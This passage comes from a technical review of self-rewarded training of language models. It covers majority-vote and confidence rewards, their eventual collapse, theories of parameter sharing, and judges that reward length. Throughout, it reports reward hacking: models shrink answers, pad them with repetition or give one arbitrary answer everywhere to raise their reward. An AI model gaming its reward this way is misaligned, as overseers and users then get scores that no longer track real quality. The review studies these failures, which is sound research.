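| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform, on average | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the tokens written | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty about the next token, on average | Repetition |
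| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

The answers are short because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.12, while one of 200 tokens has about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model can therefore greatly increase this reward by leaving out the reasoning.

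Averaging removes the penalty on length but lets a model raise its reward by padding. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for 900 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to about −0.06. The repeated text contains no mathematics, but it is very predictable, so it raises the measured confidence and therefore the reward.

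He and colleagues suggest that the probability reward could be repaired by replacing the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean or with the average log-probability. That would probably stop the answers from shrinking. But the average log-probability is exactly their trajectory-level reward, which led to repetition, and the geometric mean ranks answers in the same order, so either change would replace shrinking answers with repetitive ones.

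Majority voting and self-certainty held up best and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that majority voting avoids these token-level tricks because it scores only the final answer. Majority voting still followed the same course as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on the AIME and AMC tests at first matched or exceeded the accuracy from training with correct answers, then fell while agreement continued to rise.

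To test whether poor settings caused the decline, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature (which controls how random the outputs are), the batch size for updates, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Some changes delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every setting eventually led to it. They then combined the most stabilizing choices in one long run, which collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues' run began to decline within half a pass, so settings and the choice of model can together greatly affect the timing.

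The two groups observed different changes in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting reduced entropy faster than training with correct answers did. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, the text before the answer had very high entropy. Both results are compatible with a reward that depends only on the final answer. Monitoring for falling entropy could therefore miss the most extreme collapse described here.

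### Small training sets that do not collapse

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. The model therefore saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and once or twice in the largest.

Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, agreement rose while accuracy fell. The researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did. Every run had the same number of updates, so that cannot explain the difference. The threshold for harm lies somewhere between 128 and 512 problems for this model and these settings, and it may be quite different for others.

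With 32 problems, agreement quickly approached 100 percent and accuracy on those problems remained high. He et al. think the model memorizes the individual problems, which requires only small, local changes to its weights. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, although a correlation between KL divergence and collapse does not show which causes the other.

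Shafayat and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, based on training a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on an answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once the votes are unanimous, every solution gets the same reward and the model stops changing. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward a habit that produces agreement on every problem.

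In a further experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each DAPO problem from the untrained model and picked 32 problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. They then trained the model on these problems with the majority-vote reward. Each vote during training used only 8 samples, so one or two of the 32 votes were right at a few early steps. After 100 steps none were, and the model grew steadily more certain of its wrong answers. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and the AMC problems rose.

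This is not surprising, because an update strengthens the whole text of a solution, not only its final answer. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain useful habits, such as working in steps and putting the result where the grader checks for it. He and colleagues cite a similar earlier explanation, that the first gains from intrinsic rewards come from learning the expected output format. If that is the reason here, the gain should be modest and stop once the model has learned the format. The experiment does not show whether the gain came from better formatting or better mathematics.

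A smaller test supports the same conclusion. He et al. used the trajectory-level reward to train the model on six problems, one at a time, for which its most confident solution was mostly wrong. After training, the model correctly solved two other problems that it had initially got wrong. But these two were not typical, because the model's most confident solutions to them had usually been right in an earlier experiment. Any training that made the model follow its confidence more closely could have fixed them, and would have made it worse on problems where its most confident solution was wrong. The effect of such training therefore depends on how often the model's most confident answer is right.

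### Other models, other subjects and images

Models differ widely in how long they train before reward accuracy collapses. He and colleagues tracked what they call reward accuracy, the share of solutions for which the majority-vote reward matches the reward a correct answer key would give. It collapsed within 40 steps for Llama-3.1-8B and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on worked examples lasted longer before it collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one, stayed above 80 percent throughout.

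That last result is a problem for He and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable. Their theory is that intrinsic rewards mainly strengthen answers the model already prefers, which gives a reason to expect that models that are often confidently wrong will eventually decline. Their experiments show that collapse is common and that tuning usually only postpones it. But a run that ends without a collapse can't show that one would have come later. With deliberately harsh settings, reward accuracy fell below 1 percent in all seven models they tested, after 14 to 195 steps depending on the model. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from training with correct answers.

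Many published comparisons give only final scores and show little about what happens with longer training. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, majority voting brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 78.2 percent, the same score as a common method that used correct answers. On commonsense questions, the two methods scored 81.9 and 82.9 percent respectively. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could cheat the vote, for example by answering 0 to every problem, but they do not report that this happened.

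In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested majority-vote training on models that take images and text. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on two benchmarks of mathematics problems with pictures, before and after training.

| Model | MathVision | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8 → 9.6 | 6.8 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5 → 21.3 | 18.2 → 19.1 |
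| InternVL3-8B | 20.8 → 22.8 | 23.6 → 23.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 → 51.7 | 48.2 → 46.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8 → 48.2 | 38.6 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6 → 40.2 | 35.2 → 37.1 |

Three of the six models improved on both benchmarks, two got worse on both and one had mixed results. The weakest model lost the most, with its accuracy falling by a quarter on MathVision and by more than a third on DynaMath. Many of the other changes are too small to interpret. Wu and colleagues used 304 MathVision problems, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of almost 3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B's loss of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

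Training also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B better at giving its usual answer but worse at finding alternatives, a loss that ordinary accuracy does not show. Training on a set of geometry problems raised the model's accuracy on MathVision from 25.0 to 27.5 percent. But after majority-vote training, the share of MathVision problems that it solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 66 to 58 percent. Training with correct answers lowered that share too, but only to 63 percent.

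Overall, this is weaker evidence than the experiments with text. Wu and colleagues ran majority-vote training as a baseline for a rival method they were promoting. Their before-and-after scores also do not show whether accuracy rose before it fell or never rose. However, they report that majority voting made entropy drop rapidly, as He and colleagues had found with text.

### Is "extremal" the right diagnosis?

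Gao and colleagues' work provides a clear case of extremal failure. Their reward model is fixed, so a given answer gets the same score throughout training, but the language model changes which answers it writes.

Under the majority-vote reward, the score for a given answer can change during training. At the start of Self-Rewarded Training, the answer 1 to the question about perfect squares would have earned nothing unless it won the vote. By step 1,200 it earned the full reward, because the model's other 31 answers had also become 1. Training therefore changed the scorer along with the model, rather than moving the model into a region where a fixed scorer had always been wrong.

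This can still be called extremal if the term applies to whole models rather than single answers. For a given set of problems, a model's average agreement is a fixed function of its probabilities, and training leads to models far from those for which higher agreement meant higher accuracy.

Very high agreement alone does not explain the failure. The model trained on 32 ordinary problems reached nearly full agreement on them and remained accurate. The collapsed models reached it through a habit they applied to every problem, so measuring agreement is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

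Shafayat and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. They collected the untrained model's majority answers once and then rewarded the model for matching that fixed list. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary method at its best point. With a fixed list, answering 1 to everything earns reward only on problems where the untrained model's majority answer was 1. This suggests that the collapse depended on the scorer changing with the model, and that optimization pressure alone would not have produced it within the same training time.

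Before using a fixed reward model, a tester can look for extremal faults by giving it odd texts, such as ten-page answers, and checking which ones score well. The same test cannot find the fault in a majority vote, because an answer has no score until the model has produced the other 31.

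## Why training on one's own majority answers helps, then collapses

Majority-vote training does not check answers against correct ones, so its early gains need explaining as much as its later collapse. A common explanation for the gains is sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favoured. A theorem by He and colleagues about sharpening on a single problem explains why accuracy can rise, but not why a model would end up giving the same answer to every problem.

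### Sharpening one problem at a time

The proof's objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective is found by multiplying the current model's probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has total probability p, the majority-vote reward therefore increases its odds, p/(1 − p), by a factor of e^(1/β).

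One training step moves only part of the way to this optimum, so the factor is an upper limit, and it can be very loose. With β = 0.001, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the limit is e^1000. At that setting, the size of the training step, rather than the penalty, determines how fast the model sharpens.

Suppose each training step doubles the odds of the majority answer. On one problem, a wrong answer starts with 40 percent of the probability, the right answer with 35 percent, and other answers with the remaining 25 percent. The odds of the leading wrong answer rise from 2/3 to 4/3, 8/3 and then 16/3. After three steps, that answer has 84 percent of the probability and the right answer has only 9 percent.

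Suppose 40 percent of the problems in a set look like this one. On the other 60 percent, the right answer is the most frequent and starts at 40 percent of the model's answers, so accuracy on those problems equals agreement with the majority answer.

| Step | Agreement | Accuracy where the majority is wrong | Accuracy over the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 44% |
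| 2 | 73% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 54% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Accuracy rises because the original model's majority vote was already more accurate than its individual answers. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, and every other answer less often, the most common answer in a large sample will almost always be right. Training on the majority answers makes each single answer as accurate as that vote, which helps anyone who asks the model only once.

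As sharpening continues, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the first majority was right, though it can slightly exceed this limit along the way. For instance, suppose the right answer starts at 60 percent on half of the problems, and on the other half it starts at 40 percent, behind a wrong answer at 45. Accuracy starts at 50 percent, rises to about 51 and returns to 50. Sharpening alone can therefore produce a small rise and fall, but it cannot bring accuracy near zero unless nearly all the original majorities were wrong.

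By the theorem, p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes at least some minimum progress. The final policy is then the original model restricted to solutions that end in the majority answer, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Such a model would still write ordinary derivations and give different answers to different problems, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model did neither.

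### How well the theorem's assumptions hold

He and colleagues tested the theorem on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. Each majority answer started with 7 to 15 percent of the samples. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and exceeded 98 percent by step 50, and the majority answer stayed the same on all four problems.

In a related test, the researchers trained a model on 25 problems, again one at a time, with the trajectory-level confidence reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. On 22 problems, training did not change whether this answer was right. Of the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

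The first test probably overstates how common stable majorities are, because an answer with a small lead nearly always wins a vote of 1,024 samples. The usual training runs by He and colleagues use only 8 samples per vote. In the example above, where a wrong answer leads the right one by 40 percent to 35, the right answer would win about 44 percent of 8-sample votes, assuming the other answers are too scattered to win and a coin flip settles ties. A few lucky votes early in training could therefore reverse the lead.

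Another of their experiments fits the theorem less well than they suggest. They sampled 8 solutions to each of 1,024 problems once, fixed the rewards, and then made 1,024 updates without drawing new solutions. Agreement reached 100 percent, which they take to confirm the formula for the optimum, but accuracy on the AIME and AMC tests fell to zero. The formula covers only the training problems, and sharpening on those does not explain why the model would fail on all others, so some effect of the training must have spread from problem to problem.

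Training stayed stable with Shafayat and colleagues' fixed list of answers, but the collapse that He and colleagues observed suggests that fixing the rewards is not enough under every training procedure. Their procedure was extreme, though, because it kept updating the weights on solutions that the current model might no longer write.

### A shared push that grows with the number of problems

Using a solvable model, Ding (2026) argues in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that collapse happens because problems share parameters. An update that makes an answer more probable on one problem can also make it more probable on others.

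Each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. Let p be the probability of plus and z = ln[p/(1 − p)] its log-odds. At each visit, the program samples three answers and rewards those in the majority. A sampled plus earns the reward unless the other two samples are both minus, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled minus, the chance is 1 − p². The difference between these is 2p − 1, and the average update to z, which Ding calls the drift, is

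F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes certain. It comes from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest. The drift is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is, so on each problem the model moves towards the answer it already gives more often. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) independently derive a formula that, for three samples, is the same drift multiplied by √2.

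Ding links the problems by writing the log-odds of problem i as u_i + λv. Here u_i affects only problem i, v affects all the problems, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v might stand for a preference for a particular number or for short answers.

Suppose half of the problems favour plus with z = 0.5, a probability of 62 percent, and the other half favour minus equally strongly, with z = −0.5. Their pushes on v cancel. If random noise then raises every z by 0.1, the plus problems, now at 0.6, push v upwards with a strength of 0.067, while the minus problems, now at −0.4, push it downwards with a strength of 0.047. The net push is upwards, so the shift grows.

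This happens as long as the drift gets stronger with confidence, which is true for |z| below ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32. Ding calls this range, which corresponds to probabilities between 21 and 79 percent, the unstable window. If the problems instead start at z = 2 and −2, the same shift of 0.1 weakens the push from the plus problems and strengthens the push from the minus problems, so the net push reverses the shift.

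The same reasoning explains why a fixed list of answers can keep training stable. If the rewarded answer on each problem never changes, the average push towards it is p(1 − p), which weakens as the model becomes more confident. The minus problems then always oppose an upward shift more strongly than the plus problems reinforce it.

### The critical number of problems

Collapse depends on whether the shared shift grows large before the individual problems leave the unstable window. With N problems, each one receives 1/N of the training, while v receives a push from all of them. If a is the typical distance of z from zero, w the shared shift and η the step size, then

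da/dt = (η/N) · F(a) and dw/dt = ηλ² · F′(a) · w,

where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time. By the time the problems reach the edge of the window, w has grown by a factor whose logarithm is λ²N · ln[F*/F(a)]. Here a is the starting value and F* ≈ 0.096 is the drift at the edge. If noise creates an initial shift of δ, collapse requires a growth factor of roughly 1/δ, which gives the critical number of problems:

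N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]).

For a = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, F(a) is about 0.058 and the formula gives 146 problems. With 50 problems, the initial shift grows only 2.8-fold, to about 0.14, before the model becomes too confident on the individual problems for the shift to grow further. With 500, the formula gives a growth factor of about 29,000, far more than enough to flip every minus problem. Adding problems makes collapse more likely because it slows learning on each one and gives the shared shift more time to grow.

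The figure of 146 falls between the 128 problems that were safe in experiments by He and colleagues and the 512 that were not. This is not evidence for the theory, because the values of λ and δ here are invented and Ding did not measure them in a language model. The theory does predict the direction of the effect, and that models with less confident initial answers should collapse with fewer problems. Untuned base models in those experiments did start with higher entropy and collapse sooner than versions with further training, but that training also changed much else.

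Ding's simulations include the random samples, votes and batches that the equations leave out. Initially, 80 percent of the majority answers are right. When a run collapses, the model gives the same one of two possible answers to every problem, so agreement reaches 99.9 percent and accuracy falls from 80 to 50 percent. With a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the transition comes at about 536 problems. With λ = 0.2, it comes at about 100, whereas the formula gives 146 with the δ assumed above.

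The formula is better at predicting how the threshold changes. It predicts that N_c should fall roughly as 1/λ², and the simulated exponent was −2.2. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled the threshold, and sampling 16 answers per vote instead of 3 roughly tripled it. Answers to problems that started outside the unstable window never changed, even with 16,384 such problems. But runs on a mixed set still collapsed at about 14,700 problems when 30 percent started near even odds, so a set can be unsafe even if the model starts out confident on most of its problems.

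Sharing parameters can also protect against collapse. If becoming more confident in plus on one problem makes the model more confident in minus on problems where it favours minus, all the problems leave the unstable window sooner. In the simulations, a strong enough effect of this kind prevented collapse at every size up to 32,768 problems. The theory therefore doesn't imply that every model has a critical number of problems.

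### A small network with the shared push removed

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network first learned from correct answers until it was 82 to 92 percent accurate, then trained on its own majority votes.

In one version of the network, the program subtracts the output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, so any change that favours plus on every input cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. Ding then restored a shared push by adding an adjustable term that favours one answer on every input. Once this term was at least as strong as an update's effect on its own problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that collapse in this network requires a shared push, because the experiment both removes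 and restores the proposed cause.

The version without the subtraction collapsed more often with larger training sets. In one setting, it collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all runs with 512 or more. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer everywhere, but the shared push still reduced accuracy to chance because the network settled on another arbitrary rule.

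Predictions of collapse from measurements before training were much less successful. Across 924 runs, the average predicted probability of collapse was 46 percent, but 71 percent of the runs collapsed. Ding also compared the prediction for each combination of settings and training-set size with what most of its runs did. The two agreed for 71 percent of combinations, slightly fewer than the 73 percent from always predicting collapse. The measurements ranked the risk of different runs fairly well. But for one network, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared push.

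Ding attributes part of this error to changes in how strongly the problems affect one another, which the theory treats as constant. In some networks, the protective effect weakened within one pass through the data. But the networks without the subtraction changed little in this respect and still collapsed more often than predicted, so the theory is missing something else too.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

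If training on one problem changes the model's output on others, a wrong majority vote on a problem need not make the model worse at it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect in pretrained language models. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The majority-vote update still raised the expected ground-truth reward on 82 percent of them, according to a first-order estimate.

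The researchers compared updates from majority-vote and ground-truth rewards on the same sampled solutions. They measured the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Even ground-truth updates from different problems are not very similar, so the researchers split the problems into halves and used the agreement between the halves' ground-truth updates as the standard. The last column below removes the effect of sampling a limited number of problems, and its values can exceed 1 because of estimation error.

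| Model | Ground truth against ground truth | Majority vote against ground truth | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

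So before training, the two rewards push each of these models in nearly the same average direction. Wilson and colleagues explain this by how errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 have a sum of length about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but 100 if they all point the same way.

A larger batch reduces the relative size of voting errors much less when the errors are even slightly aligned. In a hypothetical batch of 256 problems, every ground-truth gradient and every error has length 1. The gradients have an average pairwise cosine of 0.02, close to the value measured on problems with a correct majority, so their sum has length √(256 × (1 + 255 × 0.02)), or about 40. If 100 votes are wrong in unrelated ways, the sum of the errors has length about 10, a quarter of the gradient sum. With four times as many problems and errors, that ratio falls to 13 percent. But if the errors also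 have an average pairwise cosine of 0.02, the ratio is 44 percent in the smaller batch and still 40 percent in the larger one.

In large batches, whether the errors share a direction, which Wilson and colleagues call coherence, therefore matters more than how many there are. They tested this by changing the ground-truth rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped about 10, 20 and 30 percent of the rewards at random, the corrected cosine was 1.00, 1.01 and 1.04, although the last value was too noisy for a confidence interval. When they instead flipped the same shares by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.77, 0.29 and −0.13, so at 30 percent the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

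The result for random flips mostly follows from arithmetic. Flipping each reward with probability ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, so a 30 percent flip rate shortens it by 60 percent without changing its direction. More informatively, real majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to one another as updates from random rewards. The majority vote also gave the wrong reward to only 7.5 percent of solutions in this comparison. The self-certainty reward, which favours confident answers on every problem, had a corrected cosine of 0.90.

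These comparisons exclude problems on which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because ground-truth rewards produce no update for them. Majority voting can still produce one when the solutions are wrong in different ways. With these problems included, the corrected cosine for Qwen3-4B-Base was 0.985, still compatible with 1. But the majority-vote update went from 14 to 62 percent longer than the ground-truth update, and its component perpendicular to the ground-truth update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the ground-truth update's length. A hard training set with many such problems could therefore be riskier than the table suggests.

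### Similar updates, different results

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with majority-vote and ground-truth rewards, each for 26 steps of 256 problems. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly the same for the first 15 steps. On a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, however, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with the majority-vote reward and to 84.5 percent with the ground-truth reward by step 20. The equivalence is only local, since similar updates at each point of a run can still lead to different models.

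Small errors may add up over many steps. If the errors of successive updates were unrelated, their sum would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Over nine steps, the sum grew slightly faster than that, but much more slowly than the sum of the ground-truth updates. A larger batch did not close the gap in held-out accuracy, so random errors within each batch are probably not the main cause of that gap.

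Majority-vote training also corrected some wrong majorities. Among the 134 hardest held-out problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority, and 13 of these had a correct one by step 20, about three times the number expected from resampling alone. A theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain this, since the model never trained on these problems. The 60 percent limit in the sharpening example is therefore not strict for real models, because what they learn on one problem can correct the vote on another.

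These runs end too early to explain the collapse. In 26 steps, the model saw about 6,700 problems, roughly as many as Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when its accuracy peaked. The majority-vote model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that stage.

### Predicting the winning answer before training

The theorem on sharpening assumes that the initial majority answer wins, but Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show that chance often decides between two close answers. They say a question locks into an answer when that answer's probability reaches 95 percent. In 1,792 cases where they continued training after this point, no other answer overtook the winner.

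If each answer has its own parameter, and the training steps are small, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

1 − Φ(ζ / (σ√η)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ζ is the initial gap ln(p₁/p₂) between the two leading answers, η is the step size and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. When the gap is half as large as the noise σ√η, the runner-up wins 31 percent of the time. A step one quarter as large halves the noise, and the runner-up's chance falls to 16 percent. Smaller steps therefore make the first majority more likely to win, whether or not it is right. The decision usually comes early, because once one answer has a clear lead, the reward increases it.

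This formula fails in actual language models because the weights are shared, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. The formula would match the results only if the steps were 12 to 40 times their actual size. Hwang and colleagues instead measured these side effects before training and used the measurements to simulate it.

Hwang and colleagues tested the simulation on three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 multiple-choice questions, usually one at a time, and answered with one of ten letters. For one model, the most probable answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 questions, so the early votes could decide whether training helped or harmed. The simulation's predictions had an average squared error 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The predictions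 were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities, and the researchers do not claim that the probabilities are well calibrated.

When training on 64 questions used shared parameters, the answer that was initially most common won 68 percent of the time, close to the 67 percent the simulation had predicted. Without sharing, it won 83 percent of the time. So in language models, as in the simulation, training on other questions can change which answer wins. The experiment does not test Ding's threshold, because its largest sets had only 64 questions, fewer than in any of He and colleagues' collapsed runs.

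### How far the accounts agree

Ding's mathematics is compatible with that of Wilson and colleagues, although they seem to disagree about whether sharing parameters is harmful or helpful. In Ding's model, pushes towards plus and minus cancel at first, as unrelated errors do in a batch. Collapse begins only when a small imbalance grows and the errors acquire a common direction. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which may be why the errors are so unrelated at first. A habit such as answering 1 to everything would give the errors the shared direction that Wilson and colleagues identify as dangerous.

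The theorem by He and colleagues describes a model that trains on one problem with a secure majority, and their tests on a language model support it in that case. The theorem does not fully explain the early gains, because Wilson and colleagues found improvements on problems outside the training set. Hwang and colleagues' results show that it also needs a correction for close votes.

The evidence for this explanation of the collapse is weakest for language models. Ding's formula comes from a two-answer model, and the experiment that removed the shared push used a tiny network that adds digits. Wilson and colleagues studied pretrained models that write out full solutions, but only before any collapse. Those models' errors grew slightly faster than they would at random, which could be the start of the process Ding describes or could have another cause.

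A direct test would measure the coherence of majority-vote errors in a language model throughout a run that ends in collapse. If Ding is right, coherence should rise before accuracy falls. If coherence stayed at the level of random rewards until accuracy fell, the collapse of language models would need a different explanation.

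## Causal failure: raising a sign of quality without raising quality

Causal failure occurs when a system raises a feature that accompanies quality without raising quality itself. For example, longer answers are often better because a writer who knows more usually has more to say, but padding a finished answer rarely improves it. A scorer that has learned to associate length with quality will reward both kinds of answer, so a self-improving system can raise its score by padding.

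In an example from Gao and colleagues, informativeness is the common cause of length and quality:

length ← informativeness → quality

Making an answer more informative changes both its length and its quality. Lengthening it in some other way changes only its length, because length has no causal effect on quality.

Suppose answers vary in length because some contain more information and, independently, some use more words to convey the same information. Each source of variation has a standard deviation of 100 words. An extra 100 words of information add 10 points of quality, and wordiness adds nothing. In natural answers, an extra 100 words are, on average, half information and half wordiness, so they go with 5 more points of quality. A judge (a model that scores outputs) can learn this relationship from human ratings. Adding 200 words of padding to an answer then raises the judge's score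 by 10 points without improving the answer.

On natural answers, this judge makes no systematic error. An answer that is 200 words longer than average is, on average, 10 points better. Shrinking the scores to correct for noise would not help, because the judge's rate of 5 points per 100 words already accounts for wordiness. Systematic error appears only when something other than information changes the length.

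### Selecting long answers and making answers longer

Gao and colleagues call causal failure a generalization of the regressional form. In both, raising a feature that goes with high scores does not raise V. In the regressional case, that feature is the error X, which has no connection with V, while in the causal case it may be strongly correlated with V through a common cause. Pure noise is thus the special case in which the correlation is zero. They expected both forms to look alike in their experiments, so they could not distinguish them using their curves of proxy and gold scores.

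Their example needs another condition, however. They say that selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better, but selecting for length among natural answers also favors the more informative ones. Selection fails only if the candidates differ in length for reasons other than informativeness. That could easily happen in best-of-n selection, because length may indicate little about quality among a hundred answers that one model gives to the same question, even if it indicates quality across many writers with different knowledge.

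An experiment can separate the forms by changing the feature and measuring quality again. A tester adds 200 words of filler to a random half of a set of answers, has people rate all of them, and runs the judge on them several times. A high score that came from random error tends to disappear when the judge scores the answer again. Under causal failure, the padded answers keep their higher scores every time, while the human ratings stay the same. Keeping the padded answers within the usual range of lengths also helps to rule out extremal failure, since the judge has seen plenty of answers that long.

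Testing one feature at a time may not be enough, since headings, for instance, might help in a long answer and get in the way in a short one. David Manheim argues in the 2018 post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that even randomized trials cannot recover causal structure well without testing all combinations of the factors. Ten features that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations.

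Manheim also uses "causal" more narrowly than Gao and colleagues. He would treat a mistaken belief that length produces quality as a source of regressional or extremal failure. He keeps "causal" for cases in which acting on the system changes the causal relationships themselves, as when people kill birds to protect crops and the insects they used to eat multiply. A self-improvement loop can also fit this definition, because once a model pads every answer, length no longer indicates information, even in answers that nobody has altered.

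### When the same model writes and judges

Suppose that in the example above each round keeps the longer half of the answers, and that fine-tuning moves the average answer to the average of that half. In the first round, average length rises by 113 words, half of them information. The judge's average score rises by 5.6 points, and so does true quality. Eventually the answers contain all the relevant information the model can supply, and they differ only in wordiness. Each further round adds about 80 words of padding, which raises the judge's average score by 4 points. After five such rounds, the score has risen by another 20 points and true quality has not changed.

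If people rated the padded answers, a judge refitted to their ratings would stop rewarding length. A model that learns from its own verdicts doesn't get this correction. Its verdicts follow the rule of 5 points per 100 words, so refitting to them reproduces the rule. More of this data makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

Rewarding a sign of quality is an old problem in language generation. Gao and colleagues mentioned in 2022 that optimized models in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes earlier work that rewarded models for using the same words as a reference text. A good translation shares many words with the reference, but the trained models used the rewarded words in sentences that were not fluent. Scorers that compared meaning instead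 of wording reduced the problem considerably.

A judge can also respond to signs of who wrote a text. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, cite two early findings. Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported that language-model judges tend to favour long answers, answers in certain positions and answers similar to their own. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models can recognize their own text, and that this ability correlates linearly with how strongly they prefer it.

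If one model writes every candidate, a judge that gives all of that model's text the same bonus would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. The bonus matters if the loop also compares the model's answers with text from elsewhere, such as a human reference. It also matters if the judge gives a larger bonus to answers that are more typical of the model, whether or not they are better. Training on those answers would make the model's writing more uniform.

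Pan, He, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that scores and quality diverged even without any training. They studied iterative self-refinement, in which a language model repeatedly revises a text in response to a model's feedback. According to Park and Choi, the evaluating model's scores for essays rose while the essays' actual quality stagnated or declined. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models that corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback did not improve and sometimes got worse.

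Self-judging does not always make a judge worse. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models, without human labels, to choose the better of two answers. For each pair, the model gave eight verdicts, and the program combined their average with the average of the labels from earlier rounds. The program rewarded verdicts that matched the combined label, and gave a little more reward for written critiques that closely resembled the others. Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after training with reference labels. The model also became less sensitive to the order of the two answers.

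But no writer was optimizing its answers against this judge, and causal errors do the most damage when one is. Rewarding consistency also cannot expose every bias, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is consistent in every round, whichever order the answers come in. Training does not seem to have strengthened such biases here, since the model's score on a benchmark designed partly to detect style bias rose from 75.8 to 78.3.

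### Copying the words that a judge rewards

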